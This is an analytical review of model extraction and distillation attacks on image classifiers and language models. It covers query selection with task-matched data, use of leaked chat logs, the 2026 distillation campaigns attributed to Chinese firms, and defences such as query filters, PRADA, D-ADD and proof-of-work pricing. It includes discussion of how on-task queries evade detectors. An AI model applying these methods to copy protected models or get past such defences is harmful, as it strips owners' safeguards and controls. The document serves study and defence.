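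Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate. Copying a model may breach the service's terms, and holding leaked personal records can break data protection law even if nobody trains a model on them. A company that plans to sell the copy has more to lose than an anonymous individual. Making fewer queries does not reduce these legal costs proportionally, so an attacker who cuts the query bill from $25 to $5 may save almost nothing overall.

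### The target as a labelling service

An attacker who already has matched inputs needs the target only for labels. Shafran and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the usual argument for extraction. They trained copies on the same real inputs with three kinds of label: the target's full probabilities, its top class alone, and the true labels from the dataset. All three gave nearly the same accuracy. With 30% of the training inputs, the copies also learned at about the same speed. The target's probabilities gave some advantage only with small shares, such as 5% of CIFAR-10.

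They argue that the attacker's knowledge of the data limits the attack. An attacker who can recognise on-task inputs and already has labels for them can train a classifier without the target. One who can recognise such inputs but has no labels gains only labels from the target. One who cannot recognise them wastes queries on off-task inputs, at least when the target's answers to those inputs are uninformative.

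The comparison with true labels is weaker evidence than it appears, because the inputs came from the target's own training set. A large neural network usually reproduces the labels of its training images almost perfectly, so a copy trained on its top classes and a copy trained on the true labels learn from practically identical data. The network also tends to assign one class a probability close to 100% on these images, which gives the attacker little information beyond the top class. Fresh images from the same source would have made a more demanding test.

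The target's answers can be more useful than true labels for on-task images from another source, as they were for the STL-10 images that Correia-Silva and colleagues used. Most attackers could realistically get only this kind of data.

Buying labels is also not always possible. Shafran and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field where labels are probably expensive and the target model may be the cheapest source of them, though they did not test this. Suppose a specialist charges $5 to grade a retinal scan. Grades for 1,000 scans would cost $5,000, while a service that charged $1 per 1,000 queries would return its own grades for $1. The main expense would then be the scans, and the eye disease results in *Knockoff Nets* suggest that general photographs would be a poor substitute.

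Some labels exist only inside the company that owns the model. A lender's risk categories, for example, may depend on its own rules and history of defaults, so an outside labeller could not supply them. True labels are also of limited use to an attacker who wants the copy to agree with the target, because they do not reproduce the target's mistakes. The experiments in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* measured the accuracy of the copies, so they mostly do not cover attacks that aim for agreement.

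### Leaked inputs, labels and logs

Real data can also come from a leak. Liu and colleagues suggested business records as a source of queries but did not test them. The closest experiment is in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, which used a random part of the training set, although business records might match the training data less closely. How much a leak would help an attacker depends on whether it contains answers as well as inputs.

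Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to assess photographs of damaged cars, and only the photographs leak. The attacker has excellent queries but still has to send them to the classifier to get its outputs. Because the photographs come from the classifier's daily use, they may suit the task even better than the original training data if customers' photographs have changed since training. However, the attacker would need access to the classifier, which the insurer may never have offered to the public.

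If the photographs leak together with the assessors' final decisions, the attacker can train a classifier without querying the target. The true-label results suggest that this classifier could be about as accurate as a copy made through queries. This is not strictly model extraction, because the attacker does not use the target's answers, and limits on queries cannot prevent it.

A log may instead contain each photograph with the classifier's answer. The attacker can use such a log as a transfer set and train a copy without sending any queries, so the price of a label in the cost model falls to zero. A log of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the target's probabilities would contain the same data that the attacker with a 10% share had after querying, and would give the same 79.2% copy.

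Logs have disadvantages too. The attacker cannot choose the logged queries, so unless they add new ones, rare classes stay rare and methods that select inputs step by step cannot be used. The log may record only the final decision where a live service would return probabilities. If the owner updated the model while the log was running, the copy will learn a blend of the different versions.

### What exposed AI logs have contained

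In early 2026 an independent researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, a popular chat app, had left its database open. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports the researcher's count of 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app has no language model of its own and passes messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researcher analysed a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. According to 404 Media, the records contained each user's complete chat history, with timestamps, the user's settings and the specific model they had chosen. The records therefore presumably included the models' answers, labelled with the model that had produced them. At 12 messages per user, and if half of them were replies, the database would have held about 150 million answers, compared with the 10,000 used in the largest language-model extraction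 described above.

Despite the large total, anyone who wanted examples of one task from one model would have had to discard most of the records. The messages covered whatever 25 million people chose to discuss, including, as Malwarebytes reports, requests for help with suicide. The answers came from competing companies' models, and users' settings had altered some of the answers.

Codeway, the company behind the app, reportedly fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it on 20 January. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* adds that the database may have been open for a long time before that, and that it is hard to tell whether anyone else copied the data. The researcher found the same flaw in 103 of 200 other iPhone apps. A model's owner can monitor and limit queries to its own service, but has much less control over the copies of the model's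 answers that customers keep.

A second exposure, at the AI service 302.ai, contained a more mixed set of files. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes 17.6 million files that the news site Cybernews found in open storage in October 2026. More than 144,000 were AI chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions business documents. The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, so anyone who wanted only the logs would have needed considerable filtering and storage.

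Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access to the 302.ai files, and none of these reports mentions anyone using either set of records to copy a model. The exposures show that logs of model answers become public in large numbers, but no one has tested whether such logs would produce a good copy.

### Finding the training data in a mixed pool

An attacker may have a collection that contains some of the target's training data without knowing which items. *MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with membership inference, a technique for guessing whether a particular item was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to give more confident answers on their training data than on new data.

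The attacker queries the target with a small batch from the pool and trains a first copy and a membership test on the answers. The attacker then uses the test to remove pool items that seem unlikely to be training data, and chooses the next batch from the rest. Running the test on the copy's predictions, which resemble the target's, saves queries. After each batch, the attacker checks the target's answers and gives likely training items five times the weight of the others. When the query budget runs out, the attacker trains the copy further on the likely training items that were never sent to the target.

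Xiao and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 16,000 queries and a pool of 150,000 images. By default, one-third of the pool came from the target's training set and two-thirds were small ImageNet pictures. They varied the number of images from the training set, and the table gives the copy's agreement with the target.

| Training data in the pool | Ordinary selection | With the membership test | With the test and further training |
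|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| 25% | 81.1% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| One-third | 82.9% | 90.1% | 94.1% |

The method added 11 points when a third of the pool was training data, but fewer than three when none of it was. In the default pool, every CIFAR-10 image was a training image and every other image came from ImageNet. A test that could only tell CIFAR-10 from ImageNet would have seemed very good at identifying training images, so the gain may come from finding on-task images in general.

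An earlier test in the same paper supports this reading. Xiao and colleagues trained a target on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then copied it with each of three pools of the same size. Agreement was 90.3% with CIFAR-10 images not used to train the target, 91.3% with a half-and-half pool, and 92.3% with the target's own training images. Using the exact training images added two points over using fresh images from the same source, so an attacker with plenty of matching data has little reason to find out which items the target was trained on.

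Filtering can also lower agreement. When the pool contained no training data and the attacker used only the filter that removes items before querying, agreement fell from 76.3% to 74.2% because the filter discarded most of the pool and left too few images to choose from.

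## Language models: copying one skill or general ability

A bird classifier has a single task, but a general language model can draft contracts, fix programs and explain chemistry, so almost no prompt is off-task for it. The attacker has to decide which ability the copy should gain, and that decision determines the matching data. In the domain adaptation bound, the owner of a classifier fixes $T$, the distribution of the task's real inputs, whereas someone distilling a language model picks $T$. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can steer a copy towards particular skills by choosing the prompts and how many to send on each subject.

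A classifier returns a label or a list of probabilities, but a language model may return several pages of text, sometimes including its reasoning steps. The copy usually starts as a capable language model, so researchers tend to measure how much its test scores rise and seldom measure how often it agrees with the target.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared copying one skill, answering short factual questions, with copying general ability. For the single skill, they took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a standard test, and had ChatGPT write about 6,000 more like them.

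For broad imitation, the researchers gathered ChatGPT conversations that were already public, so they did not need to query the model. They used about 50,000 dialogues from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They trained copies from two sizes of LLaMA, Meta's open language model. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

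| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad, about 87,000 examples | 10 | 15 |
| Matched, about 6,000 examples | 22 | 27 |

The matched examples closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. The broad collection was more than 14 times as large and made both models worse.

Format probably explains some of this difference. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly. The 6,000 examples had answers of a few words, while the public conversations taught the copies to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues attribute some of the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the tests. They did not train a copy on 6,000 similar questions with human answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from ChatGPT's knowledge and how much from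 practice at answering briefly.

Broad imitation copied ChatGPT's style. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the broad copies did no better than the models they started from, even after training on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words).

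Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the gap would take either an enormous, varied collection of answers or a better starting model, and they considered the better model much more promising. For the one skill they targeted, matched data helped more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6,000 matched examples scored 22, compared with 20 for the 13-billion-parameter model without that training.

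### One thousand worked solutions

Two years later the starting models were far stronger. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on only 1,000 questions, mainly in mathematics and science. Each question came with an answer and a reasoning trace, the written steps towards that answer. Google's Gemini generated both. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

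The researchers began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and removed those with errors or bad formatting. They also dropped any question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They drew questions from this pool across 50 subjects, favouring questions that Gemini had reasoned about at length. The table compares this selection with simpler ways of choosing questions.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) |
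|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly across subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 by quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the 1,000 selected questions worked about as well as training on the whole pool and better than training on a random 1,000. The competition results are coarse, though, because each problem is worth 3.3 points. The model trained on the selected set solved four more problems than the one trained on the random set and one fewer than the one trained on the full pool. On the other two tests, the 95% confidence intervals for the differences between the selected and random sets include zero or end at it. A model trained on a fourth set, the 1,000 questions with the longest reasoning, scored 59.6% on the science questions,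 two points above the model trained on the selected set, but did worse in mathematics.

All these sets came from a pool of mostly mathematics and science questions, with fewer on subjects such as English and law, so most of the examples were on-task. The experiment tests selection within largely matched data, so it cannot show how 1,000 off-task examples, such as answers about cooking, would have compared.

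Gemini answered all 59,029 questions before the selection began, and the selection used the length of its answers. Choosing 1,000 examples therefore reduced the training time from 394 processor-hours to 7 but did not reduce the number of queries to Gemini. The difficulty filter needed only the Qwen models' attempts and the published solutions, so someone with a limited number of queries could have applied it first and sent Gemini roughly half as many questions. The filter also required queries to another company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which graded the attempts. Grading two attempts at each of the 51,581 questions left after the formatting check would mean about 103,000 gradings.

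The random set of 1,000 is a better guide than the selected set to what 1,000 queries can achieve. It produced almost three-quarters of the selected set's gain on MATH500 and somewhat less than half of that gain on the other two tests.

### How much the copy already knew

Before training on the 1,000 examples, the Qwen model already solved 84% of MATH500. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that the examples only activated this ability. Their own grading supports this, since only 53.6% of the answers in the selected set were correct. So many errors should have hurt a copy that was learning facts or solutions from Gemini, but a copy that was learning to work through a problem at length could still benefit.

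The examples left some of the distance uncovered. Gemini itself scored 60.0% on the competition problems. A model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1, scored 72.6%, so more data or a stronger teacher still helped on the hardest test. On MATH500 the advantage was only 1.3 points. (*s1* also introduced a way of controlling how long the copy reasons. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, traces the reported effect of reasoning length largely to cutting answers short, a criticism that leaves the comparison of training sets alone.)

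As with image classifiers, starting from a strong model reduces the number of answers needed from the target, but also makes it harder to tell how much of the copy's final ability came from the target.

### Reasoning traces and what carries over

A reasoning trace gives more information than a bare answer, much as a soft label gives more than a hard one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats the exact traces as the part most worth protecting. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company trained copies on coding and defensive security work, giving some the exact traces and others only summaries. The copies with exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Because the comparison varied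 the answers but not the tasks, it shows the value of a fuller answer but not the effect of the choice of prompts.

A clean test would compare task-matched prompts with general ones while keeping the target, the starting model and the number of queries the same. Gudibande and colleagues came closest to this, but their two prompt collections also differed in size, format and origin. The 2026 experiment by Liu, Zhao and colleagues included no clearly off-task prompts for comparison.

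Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raises the possibility that matching data to the task matters less for copying reasoning than for copying facts. Anthropic reports from its own research that a copy of a leading model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it learned from contained little on those subjects. This goes further than the findings on subliminal learning, which has passed preferences between language models but not skills of this kind. If the result holds generally, a developer could improve a copy's chemistry by training it on a leading model's answers to programming problems.

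Anthropic gives no figures for this, and the 2023 results suggest the opposite, since broad imitation improved nothing that the tests measured. Both could be true, because a fact about chemistry has to appear somewhere in the training data, while the habit of checking each step can apply to any subject the copy already knows. The improvement on science questions in *s1* doesn't settle the matter, because the training pool included science questions as well as mathematics.

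The two sources also differ on safety. Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a copy, while Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies produced less toxic text when trained on more ChatGPT conversations. The prompts may explain the difference, because public conversations include requests that ChatGPT declined, and a copy can learn to decline them too. A collection of only coding problems would offer few such examples.

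### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and a reply, to three Chinese companies. Its September report added larger figures and more companies. Many of the prompts concerned agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps using other software.

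| Company | Reported | Exchanges (at least) | Period | Skills or uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | not given | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | not given | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | not given | agentic coding, tool use |
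| Alibaba | September | 151 million | May to July 2026 | agentic tasks, software engineering, low-level code, long tasks |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | May to July 2026 | reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | reasoning, cleaning training data, grading |
| Xiaomi | September | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | improving training data from conversations and coding sessions |

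The skills are narrower than general ability but much wider than a classifier's task. The target of a copying campaign can also change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent conversations between their own models and customers to Claude, and trained on the replies. Customers' requests are probably the closest thing to in-distribution data for training a general assistant, because they record what people actually ask an assistant to do. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the replies. SenseTime, another accused company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. Like leaked conversation logs, these transcripts provide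 training data without any queries by the buyer.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, reports a campaign that had begun by the first week of July and targeted the model's reasoning.

The US government joined the accusations that month with an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and put the total since late 2024 at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The skills targeted included legal work and creative writing (DeepSeek), mathematics (Moonshot), customer service dialogue (Alibaba) and coding (StepFun).

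The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are evidence of effort, but they don't show what share of a model's ability came from distillation. The advisory's timeline is also hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those two models came out after that period, and months after the original R1, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

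### Why the counts do not measure query efficiency

Query efficiency means the improvement in the copy for each query. For a chosen skill it could be written as

$$\frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{N}$$

where $S_{\text{with}}$ is the copy's score after training on the target's answers, $S_{\text{without}}$ is the score the same developer would have reached without them, and $N$ is the number of queries. Gudibande and colleagues supply all three for their larger model, at least approximately: 27, 20 and about 6,000. The disclosures supply only a rough $N$. The resulting gain in the accused companies' models is unknown, so the exchange counts do not show whether these campaigns used queries well or badly.

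The counts are also an imprecise measure of $N$, because many exchanges did not produce an answer for a copy to imitate. Anthropic believes that Zhipu used more than 3 million exchanges mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria so that its own model could learn from the grades. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal research software.

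A small campaign may also be effective. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February were less than 1% of the total reported at the time, but they were two and a half times the size of the entire *s1* pool. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It doesn't say how many exchanges it used, which would be the most useful number for estimating how much of the campaigns' traffic was necessary.

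The same difficulty applies to reports of success in stopping the campaigns. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new measures had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters story, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives the reduction in reasoning tokens, which fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of their former number. O'Shei reports that OpenAI measured the success rate of its own test attacks on protected reasoning, which fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

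These figures don't measure how much worse the copies became. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If a 99% cut applied evenly to exchanges, about 30,000 a day would remain, and two days of them would match the *s1* pool. When Muennighoff and colleagues used a training set 59 times smaller in *s1*, their model solved one fewer competition problem if they chose the examples carefully and five fewer if they chose at random. A distiller who could still get answers to the most useful prompts might therefore lose little, while one left with an arbitrary subset would lose more. But *s1* started from a much weaker model than these companies now have, and its results may not carry over to their scale.

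### Theft, or ordinary practice

Distillation is a normal way to build language models. Anthropic notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. It objects to distillation done covertly, on a large scale and without the owner's permission. Fortune (2026) presented the February accusations as part of a dispute over what counts as theft and what is standard industry practice. All the counts come from the companies that own the models, which have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic also uses the counts to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

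Independent writers disagree about how much the campaigns matter. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation threatens US security and competitiveness because it lets rivals build better AI than they otherwise could. An analysis in Just Security similarly concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

*The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, is more cautious. It accepts that developers use distillation to transfer specific skills such as mathematics or coding, but says they also use other companies' models to write training examples, compare answers or check results at many stages, often with several other steps before the final model. Longer chains make it harder to tell what the original model contributed. For example, an answer from Claude might train a small model used only to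 filter data for a larger one.

This caution seems justified for claims about whole models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. The accused companies also have strong pretrained models, their own data and their own reinforcement learning. To measure how much the target's answers contributed, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with those answers and once without, keeping everything else the same. Only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

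## Detecting off-task queries, and what matched data does to detection

The owner of a model sees every query before answering it, and many of the attacks described so far send inputs that an ordinary customer would not. For example, a bird classifier's customers have little reason to submit photographs of sofas. Several defences look for such queries and block them, answer them falsely or make them expensive. These defences often work well against attackers who lack task data, but researchers have seldom tested them against attackers who have it.

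### A filter in front of the model

Atli and colleagues built a filter that classifies each incoming image as a normal input or a general photograph. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, froze its weights and trained only a new final layer. They used the target model's own training images as examples of normal inputs and 90,000 ImageNet photographs as examples of general ones. Training the final layer takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

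They tested the filter using the target's test images to represent honest customers' queries and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs to represent an attacker's. The last column below gives the best result from three existing methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, each set to let through 95% of normal inputs.

| Target | General photographs caught | Normal inputs let through | Photographs caught by the best existing method |
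|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, 5 grades | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Birds, 200 species | 93% | 93% | 43% |
| Objects, 256 classes (Caltech) | 63% | 56% | 13% |

Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, object that the filter was trained on the same kind of photographs the attacker sent, which an owner could not count on having. The results barely changed when the attacker used OpenImages instead of ImageNet, which partly answers the objection. But OpenImages is also a broad collection of everyday photographs, so the results might differ for an attacker with more unusual images.

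### Why a narrow task is easier to guard

Retinal scans look much alike, and general photographs look nothing like them. The object classifier, however, accepts pictures of almost anything and shares many classes with ImageNet, so general photographs are often normal inputs for it, and no filter can reliably separate them from legitimate queries.

Let $P$ be the distribution of normal inputs and $G$ that of general photographs. A filter flags some set $A$ of possible images. It catches a share $G(A)$ of the photographs and lets through a share $1-P(A)$ of the normal inputs, so the two rates add up to

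$$G(A) + 1 - P(A) \;\le\; 1 + s, \qquad s = \sup_A \left|G(A)-P(A)\right|$$

The distance $s$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Guessing gives a sum of 1, while the filter reached 1.98 for retinal scans and 1.19 for objects.

Half the divergence in the domain adaptation bound is at most $s$, so when queries are hard for any filter to tell from normal inputs, the bound also guarantees that what the copy learns from them carries over to the task. Queries that are easy to detect can still produce a good copy. Atli and colleagues copied the traffic-sign classifier well using general photographs, although their filter would have caught 99% of them. The filter is most useful to owners in cases like this.

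Even good detection rates can produce many false alarms, because attacks are rare. If 1% of the queries to the bird classifier came from an attacker, 10,000 queries would set off 93 correct alarms and 693 false ones. An owner can reduce false alarms by judging each client on many queries together.

### PRADA's test of distances

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines how a client's queries relate to each other, regardless of what they depict. For each new query, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier query that the target model put in the same class. To save memory, it stores only some of the earlier queries for comparison.

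Juuti and colleagues assume that an honest client's distances roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as distances between random points in a bounded space nearly do. The attacks they studied made most of their queries artificially, often by altering earlier images by a fixed amount. Many of the distances were therefore almost the same, which produced spikes instead of a bell curve. Once PRADA has about 100 distances, it calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic

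$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar x$ is their average and $a_i$ are constants derived from the normal distribution. A value near 1 indicates a bell curve, and a value below the owner's chosen threshold raises an alarm.

For a digit classifier, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 raised no false alarms and caught two attacks within 130 queries, the first 100 of which were unaltered images. It caught a third attack after 5,560 queries. For a traffic-sign classifier, the threshold that avoided false alarms missed one of four attacks. A higher threshold caught all four but often raised false alarms for one kind of legitimate client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

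Natural on-task queries can look like ordinary use, which weakens both methods.

Atli and colleagues support this conclusion with reasoning rather than an experiment. The closest thing to an on-task test comes from research on language models. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu and colleagues applied three detectors to batches of 50 prompts. They compared the attack that uses a fixed pool of prompts, four-fifths of them ordinary user instructions, with the one that generates its own prompts.

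| Detector | Looks for | Fixed-pool batches caught | Generated batches caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | a batch that differs from past honest traffic | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | unusually similar pairs of queries | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | distances that do not follow a bell curve | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |

Each attack supplied 20 batches, so 5% is one batch. The false-alarm figures are much weaker evidence, because a detector that raises no alarm on four honest batches could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 50%.

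The MMD detector comes from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), where it was a strong baseline across fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic. Two of the three authors also worked on the benchmark in which the detector caught none of the fixed-pool batches.

### Newer detectors for images

HODA uses snapshots of the target saved during training to judge how hard each query is. The target settles on a label for easy images early in training and for hard images only later. Few of the attack queries were easy, so a client's mix of easy and hard images could reveal an attack after 100 queries. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues treat in-distribution images as normal and consider only attackers who have few or none of them.

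Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, keep the latest 16 or 32 queries from each account. For every class that the target assigns to these queries, they compare the features it computes from them with the features of its training images:

$$d_c = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_a\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left[\Sigma_r+\Sigma_a-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\right]$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the average and spread of the training features in class $c$, and $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ are those of the account's queries. If the weighted total over the classes is too high, the service returns random labels.

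This defense was very effective against off-task queries. A copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier made with CIFAR-100 images fell from 87.1% to 12.4% accuracy, close to guessing. Honest users lost little accuracy. Mei and colleagues put the loss below 0.1% in the worst case, although their results show the CIFAR-100 classifier dropping from 74.53% to 74.16%, a relative loss of 0.5%.

D-ADD was not tested against an attacker who sends only on-task images. In the hardest test, the attacker mixed in up to 10% on-task images, and D-ADD still worked. For comparison, a copy trained only on 5,000 on-task images from CIFAR-10 reached 70.5% accuracy. D-ADD would probably not have stopped those queries, since it treats such images as honest use. Correia-Silva and colleagues used STL-10 images for their on-task attack, and D-ADD treats those as honest use too.

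Mei and colleagues argue that an attacker with enough in-distribution data doesn't need to copy the model, but the attacker may still lack labels for that data.

### Less detailed or altered answers

Some defences work without recognising off-task inputs. The simplest is to return only hard labels, but honest customers then lose the probabilities they may need to decide when a person should check the result. Hard labels can greatly weaken a copy made with general photographs, but in experiments by Shafran and colleagues they did little harm to copies made with thousands of real images.

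An owner can also distort the probabilities the model returns. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tested an earlier method that does this without changing the top class, and found it gave little protection because the attacker could train on the top class alone. Another method, prediction poisoning, distorts every answer and may change the top class. As the distortion increased, the target's accuracy for honest users fell to zero, while copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still about 50% accurate.

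Kariyappa and Qureshi's own method avoids much of this cost by giving false answers only to queries that look off-task. It mixes the target's answer $f(x)$ with the answer $\hat f(x)$ of a second model trained to be wrong:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the target's highest probability and $\tau$ is a threshold. They set $\nu$ to 1,000, so an answer 0.01 above the threshold is almost entirely true and one 0.01 below it almost entirely false.

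Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defence, which gives false answers when the target is unconfident, lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, a copy of a flower classifier reached only 14.3% accuracy, against 63.6% with prediction poisoning, but both defences had lowered the target's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. This loss probably falls mostly on honest customers with difficult images, since the target is least confident about those. These customers aren't told when an answer is false. The researchers tested the defence with images from other datasets and with altered copies of 150 on-task images, but an attacker with plenty of on-task images would mostly receive true answers.

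Altering a language model's answers to hinder copying has had mixed results. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences against an attacker who did not try to evade them. Paraphrasing the answers barely affected the copy. Removing the written reasoning, which also takes it away from honest users, cut the copy's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its coding.

Liu and colleagues tested three methods that change a language model's answers to make them less useful for training. With fixed-pool prompts and ordinary training, the copy's average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points. The largest loss in any test was 3.5 points, with the attack that generates its own prompts. These copies may have learned little from the target, leaving the defences little to prevent. Anthropic reported a much larger reduction, but it concerns the data that distillers collected, not the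 copies.

### Prices tied to what a client learns

An owner can also charge more to clients who appear to learn a lot about the model. One way to identify them is to track how much of the input space their queries cover. Atli and colleagues mention an earlier method that does this, but it works only for decision trees, which are much simpler models.

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make clients spend computing time before they receive an answer. The client's computer has to find a string whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, begins with $k$ binary zeros, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. The service sets $k$ by comparing the information the client has gained so far with what an ordinary client would have gained from the same number of queries.

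To estimate this information, the owner trains many models on parts of the training data (250 for the digit classifier) and has them vote on each query. A query adds little to the client's total if the models agree. If $n_i$ models vote for class $i$ and $i^*$ is the winning class, the estimate depends on

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

which is roughly the chance that random noise of size $\sigma$ would change the winner. With $\sigma = 10$, a vote of 240 to 10 gives practically zero, while a vote of 130 to 120 gives 0.24.

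This is one of the few defences that its inventors also tested with on-task queries.

| Target | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 on-task | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Digits | 8,000 on-task, plus unsubmitted images | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| Digits | 10,000 from ImageNet | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
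| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 on-task | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 on-task, plus unsubmitted images | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 from CIFAR-100 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |

The puzzles made the off-task attack on the digit classifier take 289 times as long, but lengthened the on-task attacks by only 14%. Dziedzic and colleagues use plain on-task querying to represent an honest customer, so the defence cannot slow an on-task attacker much more than it slows everyone else. They consider up to twice the normal time acceptable for honest customers. Customers with slower computers would wait longer, and those with unusual data might have to solve puzzles meant for attackers.

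Raising the price for everyone has a similar problem, because the price would have to approach the cost of human labels to deter an on-task attacker. Atli and colleagues note that large upfront payments and query rate limits also make a service less useful to honest customers.

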